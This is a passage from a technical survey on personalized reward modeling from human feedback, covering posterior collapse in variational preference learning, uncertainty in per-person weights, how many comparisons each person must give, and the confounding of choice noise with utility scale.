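The spread in the language experiments doesn't measure this uncertainty. Poddar and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for Pets and to 0 for UltraFeedback. When $\beta$ is 0, some single value of $z$ does at least as well on the objective as any spread of values, so nothing keeps the distribution wide for a person who has answered only two questions. The trained models therefore give each person a utility function without usable error bars. The scale of the scores also varied greatly with $z$, which made it harder to train robots on them.

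### Posterior collapse

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the decoder often learns not to use $z$. The encoder then outputs nearly the same distribution for everyone, usually the prior, and the model becomes a single reward model again. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other encoder-decoder models.

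Collapse would be especially misleading in bargaining, because it makes people appear to agree. If Ana likes long answers and Ben likes short ones, a collapsed model gives both the same utility function, so maximizing the Nash product selects whatever that function ranks first.

Kim and Kim's test creates an imaginary opposite of each person by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of that person's comparisons. If the encoder has learned anything about preferences, it should place the two far apart. On Pets, a model based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama passed the test. The mean of $z$ changed sign after the swap while the variance stayed the same, which makes sense because the opposite person is just as predictable but prefers the other answer every time. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, neither the mean nor the variance changed, which indicates collapse.

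They also counted active units, the numbers in $z$ whose mean varies noticeably from person to person. On UltraFeedback with four types, variational preference learning had no active units with either Llama model at any of three values of $\beta$.

A penalty that is too large can cause collapse, but it does not explain all of these results. With two types, the method collapsed at the smallest $\beta$, 0.0000003, yet had about 90% active units when $\beta$ was ten times larger. Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. Noisy choices about complex texts make it hard for the encoder to learn a stable signal, and the decoder can predict many choices from the text of the answers alone.

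Active units don't guarantee better predictions either. In the two-type data with 91% active units, variational preference learning predicted 62.7% of choices, compared with 62.6% for the pooled fit. So a developer should also check whether a person's own $z$ predicts their choices better than a random draw from the prior, as Kim and Kim do.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a different problem under the same name. Its encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated robot environments, which is a numerical breakdown rather than a latent variable that carries no information.

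### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy has three parts. The first adds the expected result of the swap test to the training loss. If $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the means and log-variances for a person, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ are those for the imaginary opposite, the additional loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big).$$

It is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. The second part, called a flow, applies two invertible transformations to the normal distribution so it can take more complicated shapes. Information that reverses under the swap controls how the flow shifts the distribution, and information that stays the same controls how the flow stretches it. In the third part, the decoder uses $z$ to rescale and shift its representation of each answer, which makes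 $z$ harder to ignore.

The table shows accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model. Active units are in parentheses where Kim and Kim report them.

| Data | Pooled fit | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

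The remedy prevented collapse in every setting of the main experiment, but it raised accuracy by about one point with two types and five with four. These figures are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. The pooled fit scored 50% on their two-type data and over 62% here, so the versions of the dataset must differ.

The flow seems to be the most important part. In the four-type data, the 8-billion-parameter model still collapsed with the swap loss alone, at 57.2% accuracy. This may be because the swap loss depends mainly on the directions of the means, so it can be small even when the means are close to zero. The flow alone reached 59.1%, and adding either of the other parts raised accuracy to 62.1%. The swap loss mattered more for the smaller model, whose accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.5% without it.

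When each person gave only two to four comparisons, the smaller model's advantage over the pooled fit shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. Preventing collapse makes the utility functions differ between people again, but it does not show that their ratios are right or that the spread of $z$ is an accurate error bar. Kim and Kim measured accuracy and active units. Their default $\beta$ for UltraFeedback was only 0.000003.

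### Uncertainty about a person's weights

Variational reward factorization, from Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with shared reward functions. The encoder turns each of a person's comparisons into a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and then multiplies the distributions together:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

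Suppose two comparisons give means of 1 and 3 and variances of 1 and 4. The combined mean is 1.4, closer to the more certain comparison, and the variance is 0.8. Further comparisons always reduce the variance, even if they conflict. If the second mean were −3, the combined mean would fall to 0.2 but the variance would still be 0.8. Lee and colleagues intend this variance to reflect both scarce data and mixed preferences, but under this formula, disagreement between comparisons does not affect it.

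Each shared reward function also has a normal distribution in the same space. The closer its mean and standard deviation are to those of the person's distribution, the more weight the model gives that function for that person. The weights are positive and sum to one, as in LoRe.

The last step reduces the model's confidence when the shared functions disagree. Let $\Delta_k$ be answer A's lead over answer B according to function $k$, and $w_k$ the person's weight on it. The model computes

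$$m = \sum_k w_k \Delta_k, \qquad v = \sum_k w_k(\Delta_k - m)^2, \qquad P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

If two functions have equal weight and both put A ahead by 1, the predicted probability of choosing A is 73%. If one puts A ahead by 3 and the other puts B ahead by 1, the average lead is still 1, but $v$ is 4 and the probability falls to 65%.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated people from PersonalLLM and on real people from PRISM and TL;DR, a dataset of judgments of Reddit summaries. The table shows accuracy for newcomers, using the most diverse version of PersonalLLM and the larger version of TL;DR.

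| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Variational reward factorization | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

The method did best on all three datasets, but its lead over the pooled fit was much smaller on the two with real people, at 2.0 points on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. The TL;DR test had only 20 newcomers, who gave 50 comparisons each, while the 623 newcomers in PRISM gave about ten each. Variational preference learning did worse than the pooled fit on all three datasets.

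The predicted probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies on PRISM. The average gap, called calibration error, fell from 8.4 percentage points with the pooled fit to 2.7. On the larger version of TL;DR, it rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2.

A model can be well calibrated across many people's choices without giving an error bar on one person's utility. The variance $v$ measures how much the shared functions disagree about a pair of answers, given the person's weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about the weights. Two people who weight the same two functions equally have the same $v$, even if one person's weights are known with certainty from thousands of comparisons and the other's are a guess from one. And $v$ is 0 for anyone with all their weight on one function, even if that weight is a guess.

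The method therefore gives each person a utility function, the weighted sum of the shared functions, and often predicts better, but $v$ cannot be used as an error bar on that utility. The distribution with variance $\sigma_u^2$ is closer to what bargaining requires. A developer could draw positions from it and compute a set of weights for each position, but would first have to check that the spread matches the actual errors.

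### Text as the latent variable

A written description can take the place of $z$. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model to summarize a person's preferences, characteristics and past conversations. A reward model takes the summary and an answer as input. Their method, PLUS, uses reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to write summaries that help the reward model, and trains the reward model on those summaries at the same time. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) makes a similar aim explicit by rewarding a summary according to the probability that another model, given the summary, assigns to the person's actual choice.

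Nam and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11% to 77% over the pooled fit and 25% over the best earlier personalized method. The summaries also help when included in an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o's answers with a summary beat its default answers 72% of the time.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for writing a description of each person without training a model for the purpose. A language model predicts which answer the person chose in each of their past comparisons and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong predictions, then tests sets of the remaining ones on other comparisons by the same person. The language model uses the best set to write a short description of the person, called a persona. The final prompt contains this persona and a few informative examples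 of the person's choices.

The researchers tested the prompts on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM, after selecting comparisons on which language models disagreed. They used part of each group for development and the rest for testing. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B, first as a judge that reads the prompt and picks an answer, then as a trained reward model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
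|---|---|---|
| Judge, no personal information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with both | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Reward model with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The full prompt improved the judge by about five points on Chatbot Arena and three on PRISM, but with this model the examples account for the whole gain. Personas helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama more, especially when the larger model wrote the instructions for creating them. The pooled reward model beat every judge in the table, partly because it had a larger, unfiltered training set. Adding personas to it changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

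Text has the advantage that people can read and correct it. Someone whose summary wrongly says they dislike detail can delete that sentence, but nobody can check 1,024 numbers this way. A readable description may still be inaccurate. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched its user's statement. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 56% of personas matched, compared with about 46% when the researchers paired personas with random users.

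Text also lacks a natural measure of uncertainty. Writing that someone "probably" prefers short answers does not specify a probability distribution over utility functions. A developer could generate ten summaries and compare the resulting scores, but the spread would depend on how much the language model's writing varies as well as on how much the person's choices reveal. The ten summaries could agree because they all repeat the same stereotype.

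PLUS can still supply an individual utility function, because its reward model scores every answer for a given summary, but the scores come without error bars. SynthesizeMe's judge improves predictions but doesn't supply a utility function, because it picks the preferred answer in a pair without measuring by how much it is preferred. Combining SynthesizeMe's personas with a trained reward model does produce scores, but Ryan and colleagues' results give little evidence that those scores capture individual preferences better than the pooled model's.

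## How many comparisons each person must give

The methods described so far estimate a person's preferences from two to about 50 comparisons. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer wants to know. Predicting someone's next choice takes little data. Ranking options by average utility takes a few answers each from a great many people. Measuring how much more one person values A than B, which bargaining requires, takes far more answers from that person.

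Suppose Maya chooses A over B 80% of the time, and a developer asks her to compare them five times and gets independent answers. There is a 94% chance that most of her answers favor A, so a developer who predicts her majority choice will be right about 76.5% of the time on average. The best possible figure is 80%, because Maya is inconsistent. But the developer learns little from five answers about how strongly she prefers A. About a third of the time, all five favor A, and the Bradley–Terry estimate of the difference in utility is then infinite.

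### The error in one utility difference

Maya's true difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, in units set by her choice noise. If $p$ is the probability that she chooses A and she gives $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the estimated difference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 0.25. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9, so Maya might choose A anywhere from 71% to 87% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

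By this formula, strong preferences are harder to measure than weak ones.

| How often the person chooses A | True difference | Standard error after 100 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 64 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.46 | 337 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 | 1,616 |

In the last row, there is also a 37% chance that all 100 answers favor A and the estimate is infinite.

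Bargaining depends on ratios of utility differences, which combine the errors of at least two estimates. Suppose a person's true utilities for the gentle, balanced and blunt comments on a poem are 2, 1 and 0. On a scale from 0 for blunt to 1 for gentle, the balanced comment is then at 0.5. After 100 choices between gentle and balanced and another 100 between balanced and blunt, the estimate of this position has a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.66. With ten choices of each kind, the standard error is 0.25 and the interval covers nearly the whole scale.

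These figures assume independent answers. Someone who remembers choosing A will probably choose it again to be consistent, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the error falls at the same rate, up to a constant factor, whether people give numerical ratings or choose between options, so the better format is the one that people answer with less noise. Rankings of several options do help. According to *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026), the error falls with the square root of the number of questions multiplied by the average length of the rankings.

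### A person with several weights

Developers rarely ask the same question 100 times. They ask about many different pairs and use a model to connect the answers. If the model describes a person by $K$ weights on shared features, and $x_j$ is the list of feature differences between the two answers in question $j$, the information in $n$ choices is the matrix

$$I = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j x_j^{\top}.$$

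For large $n$, the inverse of $I$ gives the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights. If the person chooses the preferred answer 80% of the time on every question, the squared standard error of the utility differences, averaged over the pairs in the questionnaire, is $K/(0.16\,n)$. A typical standard error of 0.25 therefore requires 100 comparisons per weight, or 600 for a person with six weights and 3,200 for a person with 32, as in the main version of the reward-feature model.

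*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) proves that no estimator can avoid this growth. Once $n$ is large enough, the worst-case squared error on the least accurately measured question is at least proportional to $K/n$, and it is larger if the questions cover the features unevenly. In one example, one question depends on the sum of a person's two weights and another on the difference. If the developer asks about the sum once and the difference 99 times, the 99 answers don't improve the estimate of the sum.

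With few answers, the formula can fail. By a standard result in geometry, even if a person answers 20 questions by tossing a coin, there is a 50% chance that some set of ten weights reproduces every choice. When that happens, the estimate is finite only with a penalty on large weights, and Li and Xu point out that its size depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. The developer has then largely chosen the size of the person's utility differences instead of measuring it.

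### Ranking options by average utility

One comparison per person cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility, however many people answer. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many are enough. They call one person facing one task a context. They assume that developers sample many contexts and, in each, ask for several independent choices between the same two options. A person's utilities may vary arbitrarily from task to task, so answers about one task need not help with another. They also assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same known level of choice noise.

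The obvious method gives a biased average because it limits the estimated utility difference in each context to the possible range, from −1 to 1, before averaging over contexts. Suppose everyone's true difference is 1 and they choose A 73% of the time. An estimate from ten answers can fall below 1, but the method reduces any estimate above 1 to 1. The average estimate is therefore 0.74, and recruiting more people only makes the developer more certain of this wrong figure. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers per context, so the method can need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ answers in every context to rank two options whose average utilities differ by $\Delta$.

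A different formula removes nearly all of the bias. If a person chooses A in $w$ of $m$ answers, the improved estimate is

$$H_w - H_{m-w}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1k,$$

with $H_0 = 0$, divided by a constant for the level of choice noise. Even ten choices of A out of ten give a finite value, 2.93. The formula works because the true difference equals an infinite series,

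$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

and the average value of the estimate is exactly the sum of the first $m$ terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially as $m$ grows. In the example, ten answers give an average estimate of 0.991, compared with 0.74 for the obvious method. The number of answers needed in each context therefore grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$. At this level of noise, halving the gap between two options adds about two answers per context, where the obvious method would need four times as many.

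Aiyer and Shao also give a randomized method that usually stops much earlier. The probability that a person's first $k$ answers all favor A is $p^k$, so runs of the same choice directly estimate the terms of the series. The method collects a random number of answers in each context and gives long runs extra weight to compensate for how rarely it collects enough answers to detect them. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per context on average, but the maximum number allowed must still grow with $\log(1/\Delta)$.

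No method can improve on this logarithmic number of comparisons. One answer per context determines only the population average of $p$, and $m$ answers determine only the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^m$. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that agree on all of these averages but have opposite rankings by average utility. The largest gap for which this is possible shrinks exponentially with $m$.

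The saving doesn't carry over to individuals, because the improved estimate is right on average but very noisy for any one person. With ten answers and a true difference of 1, its standard deviation is 0.71. Averaging over 10,000 people reduces this to 0.007, so the method can rank options accurately, provided that the number of contexts grows roughly with $1/\Delta^2$. Bargaining uses each person's utilities separately, so it can't average out the error across people, and the error still falls only with the square root of the number of answers that person gives.

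### Sharing data between people

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, analyze how much sharing data reduces what each person must supply. They consider a fixed list of items where each person's scores combine $r$ shared dimensions, so that $r$ plays the part of $K$. Up to a constant, the number of comparisons needed from each person is

$$r\left(1+\frac{\text{items}}{\text{people}}\right)\log^2(\text{items}+\text{people}),$$

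compared with $r \times \text{items} \times \log(\text{items})$ if developers model each person alone. For 10,000 people, 1,000 items and five dimensions, the two expressions give about 480 and 34,500. Park, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, nobody can do better. More people bring down the cost of learning the dimensions, but each person must still supply on the order of $r$ comparisons to show where they stand on them.

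The guarantee concerns the average error in predicted choices across all people and pairs, so the scores for a few people with unusual preferences could be badly wrong without changing that average much. When a preference is strong, a small error in the predicted choice probability can also mean a large error in utility. If a model predicts that someone chooses A 97% of the time when the true figure is 99%, it is off by only two percentage points, but it estimates the utility difference as 3.5 instead of 4.6.

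Data from other people cannot always make up for too few comparisons per person. The clearest results concern the ideal point model, which assumes that people prefer the options closest to their own ideal and which PAL uses. Suppose each option has $d$ features and everyone measures distance in the same way, but developers don't know how much each feature, or each pair of features, counts toward the distance. This shared metric has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown numbers, and each person's ideal point adds $d$ more.

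In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) first consider an idealized case where each comparison reveals exactly how much closer one option is to the person's ideal point. With ten features, one person alone must give at least 65 comparisons, 55 to learn the metric and ten to learn the ideal point. If 55 people share the work of learning the metric, each needs to give only 11. Real choices show only which option is closer, and they are noisy, so people must give more of them. However many people take part, each must still give at least ten comparisons for their own ideal point.

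With $d$ or fewer comparisons per person, a developer can generally learn nothing about the metric, even if infinitely many people answer. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves this for the same idealized case. With two features and two comparisons per person, for example, a developer can assume any metric and then move each person's ideal point until it fits both of that person's comparisons exactly, since there are two unknown coordinates and two measurements. Each new person adds two measurements but also two unknowns, so adding people never rules out any metric.

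There is an exception when the options fall into categories and those within each category differ in only a few ways. Wang and colleagues show that a few comparisons within a category can then reveal the part of the metric that applies to it, and that enough of these parts determine the whole metric. Each person's ideal point is still unknown. The theorem does not cover models with personal weights, such as LoRe, but it gives reason to doubt that adding more people will always make up for short questionnaires.

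### Choosing informative questions

One question can provide as much information as many others. A question's contribution to the information matrix depends on $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the person is equally likely to choose either answer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore recommends asking about near-ties. But the contribution also grows with the square of the feature differences, so a near-tie between two almost identical answers adds almost no information. In an informative question, the person has to give up some of one quality they may care about to get more of another.

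Shenfeld and colleagues build such questions in PReF. After each answer, the method refits the person's weights and computes the matrix

$$H = \sum_{s} \sigma'(\hat w^{\top}x_s)\,x_s x_s^{\top} + \beta\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $x_s$ is the list of feature differences in past question $s$, $\hat w$ is the current estimate, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new pair with feature differences $x$ is proportional to $\sqrt{x^{\top}H^{-1}x}$, and the next question is the one that maximizes it.

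Suppose the features are detail and warmth, $\beta$ is 1, and a person has answered ten questions in which one answer was more detailed by 2 units but no warmer. If they chose the preferred answer 80% of the time, the entry of $H$ for detail is $10 \times 0.16 \times 4 + 1 = 7.4$, while the entry for warmth is still 1. Another question with a difference of 2 in detail has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{4/7.4} \approx 0.74$. A question with a difference of 2 in warmth has an uncertainty of 2, so PReF asks about warmth. It can steer a language model to write two answers that differ in the desired direction, so it does not have to find a suitable pair in a list.

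The rule does not account for how predictable the person's answer is. This may matter little in practice, because the penalty keeps poorly measured weights close to zero, and the model then predicts a near-tie.

In a test on new users, PReF reached the same accuracy with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones. The table shows, for three methods, how often an answer tailored to a simulated person beat the language model's original answer. Another language model played that person and judged the answers.

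| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PReF outperforms variational preference learning only when each person gives ten or more answers, because variational preference learning stops improving. Accuracy also depends on the number of features, but it hardly improved beyond six when each person gave 40 answers on a version of PRISM that a language model had relabeled.

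Shenfeld and colleagues also asked 28 volunteers to each choose between two answers to 30 prompts, and used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers preferred a version of GPT-4o's answer tailored to them over the default version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study did not include answers tailored to someone else, so part of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

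These tests measure whether people prefer the results, which depends much less on the exact sizes of utility differences than bargaining does. Good questions help only to a limited extent in estimating those sizes. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than ¼, an unpenalized estimate needs at least 64 answers per weight, or 384 for six weights, to reach a standard error of 0.25 on the utility difference for every pair in the questionnaire.

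Many existing questionnaires are far from this limit because the answers they offer are too alike. If the answers differ half as much on some feature, measuring a person's weight on it takes about four times as many comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested the effect of similar answers with PRISM's prompts. A language model chose between answers according to one of four sets of values, such as traditional or secular-rational ones, and the researchers trained chatbots on those choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 language models, the trained chatbots matched the target values hardly better than untrained ones. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, training on choices between them gave win rates of around 70% to 90%.

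### Dividing a limited budget between people

A developer who cannot afford to ask everyone enough questions has to decide whose preferences to measure more accurately. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) studies a common way to save money, in which a language model guesses most people's choices from their profiles and humans supply only some of the labels. Because the guesses are better for some people than for others, allocating the human labels at random leaves certain people poorly represented.

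Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, gives each person a score $U_i$, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. Three larger language models also predict every choice, and their average stands in for the unknown truth when the method estimates these errors. It then repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated gain, which is approximately

$$\text{error removed} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

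where $w_i$ is a priority that the developer assigns to person $i$. With $\rho = 1$, the method maximizes a weighted average of the scores. Lower values favor people whose labels are poor. At $\rho = -5$, the same improvement counts 2.5 times as much for someone with a score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9.

With double priority for a designated group and $\rho = -5$, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a system trained only on guesses and one trained only on true labels. The experiment simulated buying labels by revealing choices from existing datasets, and the systems were trained on synthetic choices. The method could also overlook the people who need it most, because if all of the language models misjudge someone in the same way, the estimated error is small and the method collects few labels from that person.

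In this work, "utility" means the accuracy of the labels about a person, not how much the person values an outcome. But the allocation problem also arises in bargaining, where an inaccurate estimate for one party can change the outcome for every party. To get equally accurate utilities, a developer would have to ask people with strong preferences more questions, because their differences are harder to measure.

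### What existing datasets contain

Public datasets hold far fewer comparisons per person than these calculations require. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 27,172 exchanges between participants and various chatbots. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a larger dataset with annotators from the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. The table shows the standard error each dataset would allow for a median person who chooses the preferred answer 80% of the time, which corresponds to a true difference of 1.39. The formula is only a rough guide with so few answers.

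| Dataset | People | Median comparisons per person | Standard error, one question repeated | Typical standard error, six weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

With six weights, the error for the median PRISM participant is as large as the difference. Chatbot Arena's early data fall much further short, with fewer than three votes per user. HH-RLHF has the most data per person, with 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, or nearly 1,500 each. But the public version does not record who made which choice, so it can't be used to estimate individual utilities.

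Some annotators compared many more answers than the median. Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 English-speaking people from Community Alignment who had a median of 225 pairs each. The counts are higher partly because annotators chose one answer out of four, and each choice yields up to three pairs. Pairs from the same choice are not independent, so 225 pairs contain less information than 225 separate choices would. Even for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, personal weights predicted held-out choices no better than the direction shared by everyone.

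A shortage of data is not the whole explanation. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference signal to PRISM, which has far fewer pairs per person, their method detected it and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the existing amounts of data are enough to detect strong personal preferences that fit the model, but the method could still miss weaker ones or ones that the features do not capture.

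## Scale, zero point and shrinkage in individual estimates

More answers reduce the random error in a person's estimated utilities, but they don't determine the unit of those utilities, because the Bradley–Terry model measures every difference in utility relative to how inconsistent that person's choices are.

Suppose a person's impression of an answer is its utility plus a random error, and the person chooses whichever answer makes the better impression at the time. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with scale $s$, the person chooses A over B with probability

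$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{s}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the person's choice noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model with random rewards, partly by setting this scale to 1. A fitted score difference therefore estimates $(u(A)-u(B))/s$. Doubling someone's noise has the same effect on their choices as halving all their utility differences. By the calculation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person who chose the better option 90% of the time would choose it only 75% of the time if their noise doubled.

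### Scale and taste

Suppose that, on a common scale of how much an answer matters to different people, Petra prefers long answers to short ones by 4 with choice noise of 4, and Hugo prefers them by 1 with choice noise of 1. Both choose the long answer 73% of the time. If all of Petra's other preferences are also four times as strong as Hugo's, their choice probabilities will be the same on every question, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

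Economists who study choices between products, travel routes or medical procedures call this the confounding of scale and taste. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that the scale of utility in choice models is inversely related to the error variance, so two groups with identical preferences can appear to differ just because one chooses less consistently.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to capture differences in noise between people with a positive personal factor that multiplies all of a person's taste weights. They fitted models to ten datasets of choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, food delivery, holidays and charge cards. On all ten, a model with the personal factor beat the usual model, which has normally distributed weights, by two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. However, they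 acknowledge that people's choices cannot distinguish differences in noise from differences in the overall size of their weights.

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain the better fit differently. If $\alpha_i$ is the inverse of person $i$'s noise and $\beta_i$ is the list of their tastes, their choices depend only on the product $\theta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i$. A model with separate distributions for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allows a more flexible distribution for $\theta$, so it can fit better even if everyone is equally noisy.

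*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) gives an example about household appliances. Some buyers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, which makes the two weights positively correlated. Others want rebates because they dislike borrowing, which pushes the correlation down. Buyers also differ in how noisy their choices are, which adds positive correlation because more consistent buyers have larger weights on everything. A researcher who finds an overall correlation of 0.3 cannot tell how much of it comes from these differences in noise.

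Hess and Train also define noise as the influence of factors outside the model relative to those inside it. The unit of a person's utilities therefore depends partly on the model. If a developer adds a feature that explains some of Petra's apparent inconsistency, her other weights will usually get larger, even though her preferences have not changed.

### What can be separated

Ratios of one person's utility differences are identifiable if that person's noise is the same for every question, because $s$ cancels:

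$$\frac{(u(A)-u(B))/s}{(u(B)-u(C))/s} = \frac{u(A)-u(B)}{u(B)-u(C)}.$$

Economists rely on this when they divide a person's weight on a product feature by their weight on price to find how much the person would pay for the feature.

The cancellation fails if noise varies between questions. Suppose someone's true utilities for gentle, balanced and blunt comments on a poem are 2, 1 and 0, so balanced comments are halfway between the other two. If their noise is 2 when comparing gentle with balanced comments and 1 when comparing balanced with blunt ones, the fitted differences are 0.5 and 1. Balanced comments then appear to be two thirds of the way from blunt to gentle. Such variation is plausible. Fiebig and colleagues found that the personal factor accounted for more of the improvement in fit in their datasets on medical decisions and mobile phones than in those on simpler consumer products.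 They tentatively suggest that complexity is the reason.

Additional information can help separate noise from taste. Hess and Rose say their criticism doesn't apply to models that tie noise to measured characteristics of the person or the question, or to models that use measurements other than choices. Response time is one such measurement. *ResponseRank* (2025) assumes that people answer faster when their preference is stronger, and trains a reward model to reproduce the order of preference strengths that response times suggest. In simulations, it recovered utility differences better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It ranks comparisons only within groups where the times are comparable, so it doesn't put different people on a common scale.

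### When a person's choices never vary

Suppose a person compares A and B ten times and always chooses A. If A's utility exceeds B's by $d$, the probability of this record is $\sigma(d)^{10}$, which keeps rising as $d$ grows, so the best-fitting $d$ is infinite. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^2$ to the training loss makes the estimate finite, but it then depends on $\lambda$.

| Strength of the penalty ($\lambda$) | Estimated lead | Predicted chance of choosing A |
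|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| No penalty | Infinite | 100% |

Fang and colleagues describe a 1957 theorem by Ford that gives the exact condition for finite scores. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that beat one from the other group at least once. If a person's choices always follow the same ranking, they fail this condition because the person's favorite option never loses.

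The penalty can determine the ratios between score differences as well as the overall scale. Suppose someone always chooses gentle comments over balanced ones and balanced over blunt ones, and the developer adds half the sum of the squared scores to the loss. If the developer asks about both pairs equally often, the balanced comments score exactly halfway between the other two. If the developer asks about gentle and balanced comments ten times but about balanced and blunt ones only twice, the balanced comments' score is 15% of the way from blunt to gentle. If those numbers are reversed, it is 85% of the way, even though the person chooses the same way in all three cases.

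*ResponseRank* argues that neural networks reduce the problem in practice because they give similar answers similar scores. A person's inconsistency on similar pairs can then take the place of repeated answers to the same question. This doesn't help if a single set of personal weights reproduces all of the person's choices, which often happens when they have answered only a few questions.

### How models set the unit

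The simplest approach is to leave everyone's noise at 1. Each person's scores are then in their own unit, which is enough for Nash bargaining. Adding different people's scores assumes that everyone is equally consistent, or that a more consistent person cares more.

Poddar and colleagues needed comparable scores because they were training one robot policy to serve many simulated people. They illustrate the problem with scores of 100 and 50, which fit the choices as well as 50 and 0. The difference is 50 in both pairs, so the example shows an arbitrary zero point rather than a difference in scale. But the scores from variational preference learning also varied greatly in size from person to person. In a maze task, dividing each person's scores by that person's average made performance much worse, perhaps because the zero point is arbitrary, so the average could be close to zero or negative.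 Dividing all scores by the largest one worked reasonably well.

The method they adopted replaces an option's score with the average probability that the person would choose it over the other options in the data:

$$\tilde r(A) = \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big].$$

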